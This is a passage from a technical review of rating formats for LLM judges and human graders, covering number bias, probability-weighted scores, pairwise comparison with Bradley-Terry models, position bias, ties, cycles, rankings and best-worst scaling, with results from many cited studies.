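The numbering therefore affected the ordering as well as the placement. One cause is that models favour particular numbers. On the scale from 2 to 6, the Llama models mostly answered 4, while the smaller Qwen models tended to answer 2. The Qwen models also leaned towards 2 on the scale from 0 to 4. This habit can look like central tendency on the scale from 0 to 4, where 2 is the middle grade, and like severity on the scale from 2 to 6, where 2 is the worst grade.

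Fujinuma's remedy uses the fact that models in one family share their favourite numbers. The method, contrastive decoding, runs a second, smaller model alongside the judge and picks the score with the highest value of

log(judge's probability) − λ × log(small model's probability)

The weight λ sets how much the small model counts. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a score of 2 and 0.4 to a score of 3, while the small model assigns them 0.6 and 0.2. With λ at 0.5, the final score is 3, because the small model shares much of the judge's preference for 2.

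Averaged over the four ranges, this raised the correlation of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.392 to 0.438. Nearly all of the gain came from the unusual ranges. On the ordinary scale from 1 to 5, the correlation only rose from 0.468 to 0.470, so the simplest remedy for this judge is to keep that scale. The smaller Llama judge gained on the 1-to-5 scale when paired with a suitable model. Fujinuma tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and stronger models may be less biased toward certain numbers.

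Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested larger models and other parts of the instructions. They began this work after noticing that adding one example of a 4-point answer to a judge's instructions shifted its scores for unrelated answers. They had five judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, score answers on a five-point scale with a description of each point. Then they listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals.

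None of these edits alters what a grade means, yet many scores changed. On the largest dataset, with 2,780 answers, 17% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores changed, mostly by one point. For the small Qwen3-8B, 46% changed when the descriptions ran from best to worst. Some of these scores might have changed with any rewording of the instructions, even a synonym.

The effect on agreement with people was much smaller. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores on the same dataset was 0.567 with the standard form and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the four altered ones. Li and colleagues recommend departing from convention, such as by using letter grades or a descending list, but their results don't support one layout for every judge. Roman numerals slightly raised GPT-4o's correlations on all four datasets and lowered Qwen3-8B's on all four. A team would have to test the options on its own judge, and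 most would probably improve agreement only a little.

These changes also did little to reduce leniency. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the answers on the standard form, and changing the order of the descriptions or the type of label fundamentally changed the distribution of scores only for the small Qwen model. This doesn't contradict the trial on the labour platform, where the new labels had new meanings. A comparable test for LLM judges would describe several levels of good work above "correct and helpful", and check whether the judge used them and whether the better answers received them.

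Examples had a stronger effect than labels. Li and colleagues gave the judges a reference answer together with its score. When that score was between 1 and 4, three of the judges tended to give the answers they graded the same score or one near it. A reference worth the full 5 points did not have this effect, and it produced the highest or nearly the highest agreement with human scores on both datasets that included human scores. It also changed between 35% and 49% of scores, depending on the judge and dataset, which was more than any relabelling did.

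A full-mark reference shows the judge what the top of the scale looks like, so it may have some of the same effect on a model that the higher labels had on clients. It could also overcorrect, since GPT-4.1, when given a model answer, marked the financial essays more harshly than the human grader did. Developers can separately use items with known scores to correct a judge's scores after it has finished grading.

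### The probability-weighted score

For LLM judges there is another way to get more from an absolute scale, which leaves the form as it is. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When the judge reaches the score, the software usually takes the likeliest number and throws the rest of this information away. The alternative is to average all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

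score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)

Here K is the top of the scale and P(1) is the probability that the judge gives a 1.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, illustrate this with two stories written for the same prompt. The judge's likeliest score is 5 for both, but the weighted averages are 3.84 and 3.31. Probabilities like these would produce that result:

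| | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Likeliest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 5 | 3.84 |
| Story B | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 5 | 3.31 |

For story A, the sum is 0.06 + 0.28 + 0.45 + 0.80 + 2.25 = 3.84. The top grade is the judge's most likely score for both stories, but the judge is less certain about B, and the most likely score alone doesn't show that difference.

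To find out whether such differences mean anything, Wang and colleagues used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts with one preferred and one rejected answer each. The judges scored every answer alone, on a 9-point scale. A judge earned a full point for scoring the preferred answer higher and half a point for a tie. Without written reasoning before the score, the results were:

| Judge | Likeliest score | Weighted average |
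|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |

The study also covered a second dataset and judges that saw both answers at once. Across all its comparisons, the average score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases.

Most of the gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the average score was higher for the preferred answer 72% of the time. A tie already counts as half a point, so the expected gain is 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points that Wang and colleagues measured. The same calculation for the Llama model, with ties in 35% of pairs and 69% correct among them, gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. In tied pairs, the average evidently reflects a weak but useful preference that the whole-number score hides.

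A finer scale alone does not reveal this preference. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99 points, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. The Llama model's scores tied less often, but it became no more accurate. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 also concentrated its scores on a few numbers. Extra points on a scale are of little use if the grader, whether a person or an LLM, doesn't use them well.

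Combining the two changes works better when ratings must be whole numbers. On a 99-point scale, rounding GPT-4o's weighted average to the nearest whole number left ties in only 3% of pairs, and accuracy was 86.5%.

The method works best when the judge's probability is spread over several scores. Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning first to improve its verdict, but once a model has argued for a particular grade, it usually puts nearly all the probability on that grade. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was 0.103 without the explanation and 0.039 with it. For judges that scored RewardBench answers one at a time, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by a mean of 6.5 points with the weighted average and 1.4 points with the most likely score.

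These judges date from 2024, and the result may not carry over to newer models that always reason at length before they answer. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. Without them, a developer can ask for the score several times, with some randomness in the model's output, and average the results. This estimates the same kind of average but costs more.

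RewardBench tests only the ordering of two answers, so these gains don't show that the averages are in the right place on the scale. Averaging lowers both stories' scores in the example from 5 to below 4, so both would now fail if the pass mark were 4. A weighted average can equal the top or bottom grade only if the judge gives every other grade a probability of zero, so the method pulls scores in from both ends. This reduces a lenient judge's inflation near the top, but it also raises the scores of work that deserves the lowest grade. A team that switches to weighted averages therefore has to reset its pass mark, using items whose quality it already knows.

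## Pairwise comparison: what it removes and what it adds

Every format so far asks the grader to turn an impression into a number or a label, and graders differ in how they do that. A pairwise comparison skips that step, so it doesn't matter whether a grader would give decent work a 7 or a 9. This removes one form of leniency completely, but other forms remain, and comparisons introduce some errors that absolute scores mostly avoid.

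### What cancels and what stays

In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their hidden strengths, qA and qB:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB)))

Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Now let the lenient rater from the first section make the choice. This rater's impression of an item, before noise and rounding, is *a* + *b* × quality. The gap between two impressions is

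(a + b × qA) − (a + b × qB) = b × (qA − qB)

Pairwise comparison removes the offset *a*, so lenient and harsh judges make the same choices. It also removes the ceiling on scores. The rater whose offset of 4 pushed the three best answers up to 10 would still pick the answer of quality 9 over the answer of quality 7 in 88% of comparisons.

Pairwise comparison keeps the slope *b*, so compression still makes choices less decisive. If *b* is 0.4, a quality gap of 2 shrinks to 0.8, and the better answer wins 69% of the time instead of 88%. The better answer is still more likely to win, so repeated judgments can recover the order. A majority of nine independent verdicts would be right about 89% of the time, but nine calls to one LLM judge are not independent because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

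This calculation assumes that the noise stays the same size while the slope falls, as it would for a judge who can't see the difference well. Other judges may see the difference clearly but report it on a narrow part of the scale, and for them a comparison undoes the compression completely. How much a given judge gains from comparing depends largely on which of these describes the judge, and that has to be tested.

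Leniency towards one particular item doesn't cancel either. If a judge adds a bonus *s* to its own output A, the gap becomes b × (qA − qB) + s. The table uses the four answers from the first section, with qualities of 9, 7, 6 and 3, and shows how often the better answer wins. In the last column, the worse answer receives a bonus of 1.

| Pair | Quality gap | Slope 1 | Slope 0.4 | Slope 0.4, worse answer favoured |
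|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1 | 73% | 60% | 35% |
| A and B | 2 | 88% | 69% | 45% |
| B and D | 4 | 98% | 83% | 65% |
| A and D | 6 | over 99% | 92% | 80% |

With a slope of 0.4, the bonus makes up for a quality gap of 2.5, compared with the gap of 1 it would make up for if the slope were 1. When a judge's scores vary little with quality, other features it favors can more easily decide which answer it prefers.

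Real judges show this kind of favouritism. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models compare one another's answers to 500 prompts, then measured how far each model's rating of itself differed from the average rating the other nine gave it. The differences ran from −38% for GPT-4o, which underrated its own answers, to +90% for GLM-4-Flash. On another 100 prompts, they ran from −21% to +56%. The other nine judges may share a bias of their own, so these figures measure disagreement with the group, not error. Still, with differences this large, the choice of judge could change the ranking even though no judge assigned an absolute score.

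Comparisons also don't set a zero point. Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change any probability, so the model predicts the same 88% chance that the better answer wins whether the two answers have qualities of 9 and 7 or 3 and 1. If the pass mark is 7, both answers in the first pair should pass and both in the second should fail, but comparing answers only within each pair can't show this. Programs that report strengths set the zero by convention, for example by making the average strength 0 or 1,500 points. To judge whether an answer is good enough, a developer has to include something of known quality in the comparisons.

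### Recovering an order that scores hide

Landesberg had GPT-5, the judge whose scores had tied so often, compare 7,000 pairs of answers that it had also scored separately from 0 to 100. For each pair, it could answer A, B or tie.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct, among pairs with a decision | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
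| Share of the possible gain recovered | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row measures how much better the chosen answers were than random picks, where 100% means always choosing the answer with the higher reference score.

At least 70% of the improvement comes from pairs that had tied. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were equal but the reference scores differed. When comparing the answers directly, the judge picked one in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. It could often tell the answers apart, so much of its score compression evidently came from how it reported its judgments. Accuracy rose with the gap between the reference scores, from 66.3% for small gaps to 94.1% for large ones. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which inflates the recovery figures.

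For sets of four answers, the results conflict. In an exploratory analysis of 3,741 prompts, Landesberg ranked the answers by their wins and recovered 51.3% of the possible gain, against 20.7% with separate scores. But ranking four answers fully takes six comparisons, and almost none of the prompts had all six. In two smaller tests that did include all six, separate scores recovered more:

| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six comparisons |
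|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and the GPT-5 row is odd because the same judge's separate scores recovered only 21% in the main benchmark. The two tests can't have been equally hard, so the smaller one doesn't overturn the result from 7,000 pairs. But it shows that a gain on pairs doesn't always carry over to larger sets. One possible reason is that win counts can also tie. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and all three beat D, then A, B and C tie for first with two wins each.

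Breaking ties does little by itself to improve accuracy. Landesberg also had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the scores. On 500 prompts, the share with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the judge's accuracy in finding the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

A fair test of pairwise comparison should therefore compare it with absolute scores that don't discard information. RewardBench, the set of answer pairs from the previous section, allows a rough test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4o was right in 90.5% of pairs when it compared the answers directly. When it scored each answer separately, it was right in 88.0% using probability-weighted average scores and 84.0% using the most likely scores. Switching from the most likely scores to weighted averages thus achieved more than half of the apparent gain from direct comparison. Smaller models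 did better with separate scores.

Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, tested the two formats against real candidates' exam results, a firmer reference than opinion. Six open-weight models judged the difficulty of questions from two American medical licensing exams. They rated each question from 0 to 100 and, separately, picked the harder of two questions. Comparisons gave the higher rank correlation with candidates' results in 11 of 12 cases. For the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, the correlation was 0.424 with comparisons and 0.349 with ratings on one exam, and 0.439 and 0.411 on the other.

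Each question received only one rating but took part in at least 40 comparisons. With only five comparisons per question, Gemma's correlations were 0.384 and 0.402, so its comparisons still beat the ratings on one exam but fell slightly short on the other. The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the format. The weakest model, Gemma 3 27B, did not get above 0.174 with either format, whereas single ratings from Claude Opus 5 reached 0.443 and 0.488 on held-out questions.

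### Agreement between judges, and a misleading ratio

Comparisons may also help different judges agree. Suppose one judge uses the whole scale and another uses half of it. Their scores will seem to disagree about how much better one AI system is than another, even if they would make the same choice every time. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this kind of disagreement through a ceiling, which is the reliability that a single judge could reach with an unlimited number of test questions:

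ceiling = V(systems) / (V(systems) + V(systems × judges))

V(systems) is the variance in quality between the systems, and V(systems × judges) is the variance caused by judges disagreeing about the systems. Only adding more judges, not more questions, reduces the second term.

When a panel of nine judges gave scores from 0 to 5, the ceilings on four sets of questions were between 0.60 and 0.79. When four judges instead compared each system with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, the ceiling rose to 0.986. Anand describes the comparison format as much better suited to the task, but the contrast depends on the panel. Three of the nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, were added to probe the method. For the six current models on the panel, the ceilings for scores were between 0.80 and 0.93, so comparisons have less room to improve on them. The comparison test was also small, with 12 systems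 and 24 questions. Its near-perfect agreement is hard to reconcile with the self-preference that Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured, so other panels may well disagree more.

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a much larger claim for comparisons in *Before the Action*. They gave 15 models 988 cases with incomplete evidence, such as records from before an accident's cause was known, and asked for hypotheses worth investigating. An LLM judge evaluated the hypotheses in two ways. In the "arena", it compared two models' hypotheses and chose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". With a rubric, it scored each submission alone from 1 to 5.

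Within each field, the models' arena ratings spanned 345 to 490 points, while their rubric scores spanned less than one point. Zhong and colleagues call this a compression ratio of 430 to 725, but the ratio means little because the two formats use different units. If the arena follows the chess convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, converting its ratings to the units of the Bradley-Terry formula would reduce their span to about 2.0 to 2.8 and the ratio to between 2.5 and 4.2. A useful comparison would divide each format's spread by its error, to show how reliably the format separates two models.

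The distribution of rubric scores is better evidence of compression than the study's ratio. In the scientific fields, 95% to 98% of the scores were 4.0 or higher, so the judge hardly used the lower part of the scale. The two formats also ranked the models differently, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between 0.52 and 0.82 depending on the field.

To check the arena, human experts judged 1,500 of the comparisons. Their ranking agreed closely with the judge's overall (a tau of 0.90), but much less in biomedicine (0.53). This supports the arena ranking but doesn't show that the rubric ranking was worse, since the experts only made comparisons. Zhong and colleagues kept the rubric scores, partly because arena results don't show whether the models as a group are strong or weak.

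### When a tie is the right answer

The case against pairwise comparison is that it leads judges to find differences where none exist. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots. After recording which answer each judge preferred, they told another model to make the losing answer more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts or correcting its mistakes. In pairwise comparisons, the judges then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When preferences were based on separate scores from 1 to 7, they switched in about 9%.

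The two formats differed even more on answers of equal quality. Tripathi and colleagues used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as replying in exactly three paragraphs. Both answers in a pair followed all the rules, but one had a distracting style. The judges gave both answers the same absolute score in 85% to 93% of cases, but chose "tie" in only 2% to 7% when they compared the answers directly.

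The lenient-rater model explains both results. Suppose two answers each deserve a 6, and a confident tone adds 0.3 to the judge's impression of one. When the judge scores them separately, 6 and 6.3 both round to 6, so the tone has no effect. In a direct comparison, the judge prefers the confident answer because the 0.3 is the only difference between them. Rounding hides this spurious difference just as it hid the real difference of 0.4 between answers B and C in the first section.

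Results from Tripathi and colleagues suggest that absolute scores do not resist distraction merely because they are hard to move for any reason. They also paired a correct answer with one that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules. Pairwise comparisons and absolute scores both usually identified the correct answer. When the faulty answer also sounded assertive, the comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, but the absolute scores were hardly affected. The scores therefore still reflected the faults. However, a judge can check a formatting rule without seeing a second answer, and it is less clear that absolute scores would do so well where quality is a matter of degree.

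The study is also limited because an assertive rewrite may really improve an open-ended answer, and because its largest judge had 72 billion parameters. Newer models still show the weakness, though. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) made copies of answers that differed only in added source titles, citation marks and similar decoration. GPT-5.5 preferred the decorated copy in 85.8% of one set of pairs, although it could have called a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred it in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Extra length alone did not explain the preference, and the judges seemed to reward answers for looking well sourced.

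These findings are consistent with Landesberg's, because a tie is an error only when the answers differ in quality. In Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, the separate scores tied about 4,190 times. The reference scores differed in 3,662 of those ties, so about seven in eight were errors and the other 530 or so were correct. Pairwise comparison produced only about 270 ties, so it must have picked a winner in at least 250 pairs that the reference scored equally. Those errors mattered little in this dataset, where most pairs differed in quality, but they would matter a lot to a developer comparing two versions of a model that usually give equally good answers.

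An obvious fix is to tell the judge to ignore style and call a tie when the content is equal. Zhao and colleagues tried four increasingly strict versions of this instruction, and the preference for decoration disappeared. They then tested the judges on 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the decorated one omitted or weakened a supporting step. Human annotators agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 of them. With an instruction to put correctness first, Claude called a tie in 28.5% of its verdicts on these pairs and DeepSeek in 21.0%. Under the strictest wording, GPT-5.5 picked the better answer only 2% of the time. All three still caught outright wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test based on obvious errors would have missed their failure to penalize weaker support.

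Zhao and colleagues had more success with two separate steps. One call to the model reduced each answer to a plain record of its conclusion, its reasoning and any missing support, and another compared the records. This brought the rate of correct choices back to between 96.5% and 100%, at more than five times the cost. Because the first call already notes what is missing, much of the judging may happen there.

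A tie option also needs a statistical model that expects ties. Zhong and colleagues used an extension of Bradley-Terry that Davidson proposed in 1970. With w = exp(q) for each item, it sets

P(tie) = θ√(wA × wB) / (wA + wB + θ√(wA × wB))

The number θ describes how readily the judge calls ties, and analysts estimate it from the data along with the strengths. If θ is 2, equal items tie half the time and items whose strengths differ by 2 tie 39% of the time. The model can account for a judge's general tendency to call ties, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular tie was correct. To check that, a developer needs to measure the tie rate separately for pairs known to be equal in quality and pairs with a known gap.

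### Order effects

A comparison has to present one answer before the other, and many judges favour the answer in a particular position. The formula represents this as a bonus *h* for the answer in that position. It works like a judge's bonus for its own output, except that a developer can move it from one answer to the other by swapping their order.

With a gap of 2 between the answers, a slope of 0.4 and a bonus of 1 for whichever answer comes first, the better answer wins 86% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The average is 65%, close to the 69% that a judge without the bonus would give. Judging each pair in both orders therefore removes the unfair advantage, but it leaves the choices slightly less decisive than an unbiased judge's and doubles the number of judgments needed.

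Position bias varies widely between judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs in both orders without a tie option. GPT-OSS-120b contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rate of inconsistent verdicts among three smaller judges ranged from 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76% for Llama 3 8B.

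Judges differ in which position they favour. Those in Anand's test leaned towards the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders, it picked the second answer 794 times and the first once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position preference on the same material. A correction designed for one judge may therefore make another worse.

Stronger models tend to show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's win rate strayed from 50% for 21 judges, and found values from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. It predicted that three reasoning models would all stay below 5 points, but only one did. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning models as almost immune, but it tested multiple-choice questions and searches through several documents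 rather than choices between two answers. A judge that sometimes favours the first position and sometimes the second can also have a first-answer win rate near 50% while reversing many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped.

Even a modest bias toward the first answer can matter for published results. In Anand's test, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often on average when their answer came first. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, whereas an equal advantage for every system would do little harm. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, which is smaller than the average advantage of going first. Only about 16% of the papers that Anand audited controlled the order of answers.

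Two papers differ on whether a verdict is informative if it reverses when the order of the options is swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) suggests that it carries little information. Its four judges agreed with the reference in 60% to 69% of pairs with stable verdicts, but in only 47% to 51% of pairs with reversed verdicts, which is about chance. *Tampered ML* (2026) suggests that reversed verdicts can be informative. Its judges chose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 often chose correctly in only one order, but its explanation identified the flaw in 92% of those correct choices, which means it missed or discounted in one order a flaw it had identified in the other.

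Both results are compatible with the method Xiong and colleagues used, which counts a verdict that reverses when the answers swap places as half a win for each. This is safer than trusting a single order, but it discards some real knowledge of the kind Opus showed. A developer could instead read both explanations and accept the verdict whose explanation names a fault that can be checked.

Stable verdicts can still be wrong. On one exam, Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer in both orders for 82% of pairs, but only 54% of those answers were right. Absolute scoring also has an order effect. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges that score with a rubric tend to prefer scores listed in certain positions. For most of the judges tested, randomly reordering the list a few times reduced the resulting error.

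### Cycles

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that strengths lie on a single scale, so if A is stronger than B and B than C, A should usually beat C. Verdicts that break this rule are intransitive. The simplest case is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Tripathi and colleagues found intransitive verdicts in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B as the judge and in 7.6% with the 70B version. *ELSPR* (2025) describes the problem as significant even for judges like GPT-4, and says that rewording the instructions has helped little. But some cycles occur by chance. If three answers are equally good and the judge guesses, cycles occur 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. For three answers spaced one point apart, the formula predicts cycles 13% of the time with a slope of 1 and 22% with a slope of 0.4. Ordinary noise could therefore produce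 rates like those of the Llama judges, so these rates don't prove that the judges have contradictory preferences.

Lasting cycles are more worrying because repeating the comparisons doesn't remove them. They can arise if a judge weighs different things in different pairs, for instance accuracy when one answer has an obvious error and style when neither does. The ranking then depends on which pairs are compared. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A test that compares A and B only with C ranks B above A, although A beats B directly. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looks for such patterns in sets of three models on the same instruction, with both well-matched and unequal opponents. Varying the opponents makes the ranking less dependent on a single baseline, but a genuine cycle has no correct order.

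### How many comparisons are enough

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Ten items make 45 pairs, and the 667 questions in one of Xiong and colleagues' exams make 222,111. Most of these comparisons are unnecessary. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, those results give indirect evidence about A and C, which the Bradley-Terry model uses. In this model, a win over a strong item also counts for more than a win over a weak one.

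Xiong and colleagues ran 13,520 comparisons, about 6% of the possible pairs, and then checked how many they had needed. For most judges, 10 to 15 comparisons per question gave about 95% of the correlation that 40 gave. They also review research on human graders, which found similar numbers. One analysis of 49 studies found that 10 to 14 comparisons per item gave a reliability of about 0.70, and another of 101 datasets recommended about 10.

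Comparing each of 100 items 10 times takes 500 pairs, since every pair covers two items. Judging each pair in both orders takes 1,000 calls, against 100 for one round of absolute scores. The extra calls help little if the judge is poor. On the exam with 667 questions, going from 5 to 40 comparisons per question raised Gemma 3 27B's correlation only from 0.158 to 0.174.

Each comparison yields only a win, a loss or a tie, so telling two similar AI systems apart takes many more of them. Anand estimates that a single judge comparing systems on 30 questions, in both orders, can reliably detect a difference in win rates of at least 19.1 percentage points. This threshold falls to 10.1 points with 500 questions and 9.8 with 805. Adding a second judge lowers the last two figures to 7.5 and 7.1, still slightly more than the median improvement in the published comparisons.

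## Rankings, relative scales and forced-choice forms

Asking a grader to compare every pair of items is slow, but other formats also use comparisons. Rankings, best-worst scaling and relative scales have the grader compare several items at once. A forced-choice form has the grader compare statements about a single item, so the grader can score that item without other items present.

### What a ranking contains

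A grader who ranks K answers also orders every pair among them, which gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

These pairs give less information than the same number of separate comparisons, because they are not independent. Six separate comparisons of four answers have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 of them match a ranking without ties. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking therefore hides any cycle that the grader would have produced pair by pair. A ranking of nine answers appears to settle 36 comparisons, but 19 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any one of the 362,880 possible rankings.

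One mistake can also make several pairs wrong. A grader who overlooks the best of four answers and ranks it last gets three pairs wrong, or eight if there are nine answers. Analysts therefore can't treat the pairs as independent when they calculate the margin of error. A hundred rankings of nine answers contain 3,600 pairs. If those pairs were independent, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% would be about 1.6 percentage points. If each ranking counted as only one independent judgment, it would be 9.8 points. The true margin lies somewhere between, and analysts can estimate it by resampling whole rankings instead of single pairs.

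Like pairwise comparison, a ranking removes the rater's offset and the ceiling on scores, but it also discards the size of the gaps between items. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), a study of how to train programs from comparisons alone, shows how this can do harm. In its example, one action always earns 0, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. The second action wins 90% of comparisons, so a method that counts only wins will rank it higher.

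### The same judges scoring, ranking and comparing

Yu also tested how well LLM judges use each format. The items were 2,046 short descriptions of how a simulated lunar lander behaved from some moment until the end of its flight, in 279 groups of about seven. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked each group with ties allowed, and compared some of the pairs directly. The table shows the share of pairs that the judges put in the same order as the simulator's own reward, with a tie counted as half, so guessing would score 50%.

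| Judge | Separate scores | Ranking | Direct comparison | Ties in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Ranking did almost as well as direct comparison and requires far fewer judgments. For a group of eight, one ranking replaces 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The small differences between these two columns mean little, because Yu ran direct comparisons on only 823 of the 6,792 pairs.

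Although Yu had predicted that a stronger judge would narrow the gap between the formats, Flash was better than the weaker Flash-Lite at ranking but worse at scoring. Flash used the scale badly, giving about half of the descriptions either a 9 (731) or a 0 (274). Half of the pairs within groups tied in its scores, compared with only 2.7% in its rankings. Its rankings were also more consistent than Flash-Lite's when Yu changed the order of the descriptions (0.87 against 0.74).

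Ties explain only part of the difference. The figures for Flash imply that its scores were right in about 61% of the pairs they separated, while its rankings were right in about 66% of theirs. The pairs that scores separate should be the easier ones, so the scores probably also reversed some pairs that the rankings got right. Yu used the number each judge wrote down. The probability-weighted averages described earlier recover some of the information that number leaves out, so using them might close part of the gap.

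The accuracy of 66% is low partly because of the simulator used as the reference. Both judges ranked the landers correctly almost every time when one had crashed and the other hadn't, but they agreed with the simulator only 62% to 66% of the time when one had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs, but the simulator withheld its landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions didn't cover this. The mismatch lowers the accuracy of all three formats, so it doesn't obviously favour any one of them.

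Every format performed close to chance on descriptions of nearly equal quality. A ranking of such descriptions yields as many pairs as any other ranking, but most of those pairs are noise. This mattered when Yu used Flash-Lite's rankings to train a lander, with the added requirement that it finish on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge had picked the left landing in 98% of test pairs, but in the first trial every lander crashed in every episode. An untrained lander nearly always crashes, so the judge was comparing crashes, and the descriptions lacked the speeds needed to tell a near miss from a high-speed impact. With speeds added, all five runs learned to finish on the left. But only 27% of the flights ended in a landing, against 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective, and the judge still ordered near-equal crashes correctly only 53% of the time. Anyone planning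 to use rankings should therefore test the judge on the kinds of groups it will see, including groups in which every item is bad.

### Best and worst of a small set

Ranking a long list is tedious for people, and the middle is the hardest part. In best-worst scaling, the grader instead sees a small set, usually four items, and picks only the best and the worst.

Take the four answers of quality 9, 7, 6 and 3 from the first section. A grader who picks A as best and D as worst has settled five of the six pairs with two choices. Only B and C remain undecided, and these are the two that tied in the lenient rater's scores. To separate them, the designer places each in several sets with different companions. B will be the best of its set more often than C, and the worst less often. A simple score for each item is

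score = (times best − times worst) / times shown

An item shown eight times, picked as best three times and as worst once, scores (3 − 1)/8 = 0.25. With 100 items and 200 sets of four, each item appears eight times on average, and the 400 choices yield 1,000 ordered pairs. As with rankings, the five pairs from one set share the same mistakes.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compared the two formats on sentiment intensity, or how positive or negative language is. With the same total number of annotations, best-worst scaling gave significantly more reliable results. This is good evidence for the format, but equal numbers of annotations don't mean equal effort, because a best-worst annotation requires reading four items and a rating requires reading only one. Reliable results can also be inaccurate, since a bias shared by all annotators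 would make their results more consistent.

The format also works on a large scale. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) used it to collect scores for more than 20,000 English words and reports that they are vastly more reliable than those in earlier word lists. This comparison is weaker evidence for the format than the 2017 experiment because the older lists may have differed in more than their rating format.

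Neither result addresses leniency towards a person whose pay is at stake, because raters have no motive to be lenient towards a word. Best-worst scaling would still prevent one kind of leniency there, since a manager can't call everyone the best and has to name someone as the worst in every set.

### Placing each person against the average

A relative scale, like an absolute one, gives each person a single rating, but the rating shows how that person compares with others. In the Relative Percentile Method, the best-known version, the rater marks each employee on a line from 0 to 100, where 50 stands for the average member of a comparison group. A mark of 80 means the employee is better than about 80% of that group. The rater places the whole team on the same line, and two people can receive the same mark.

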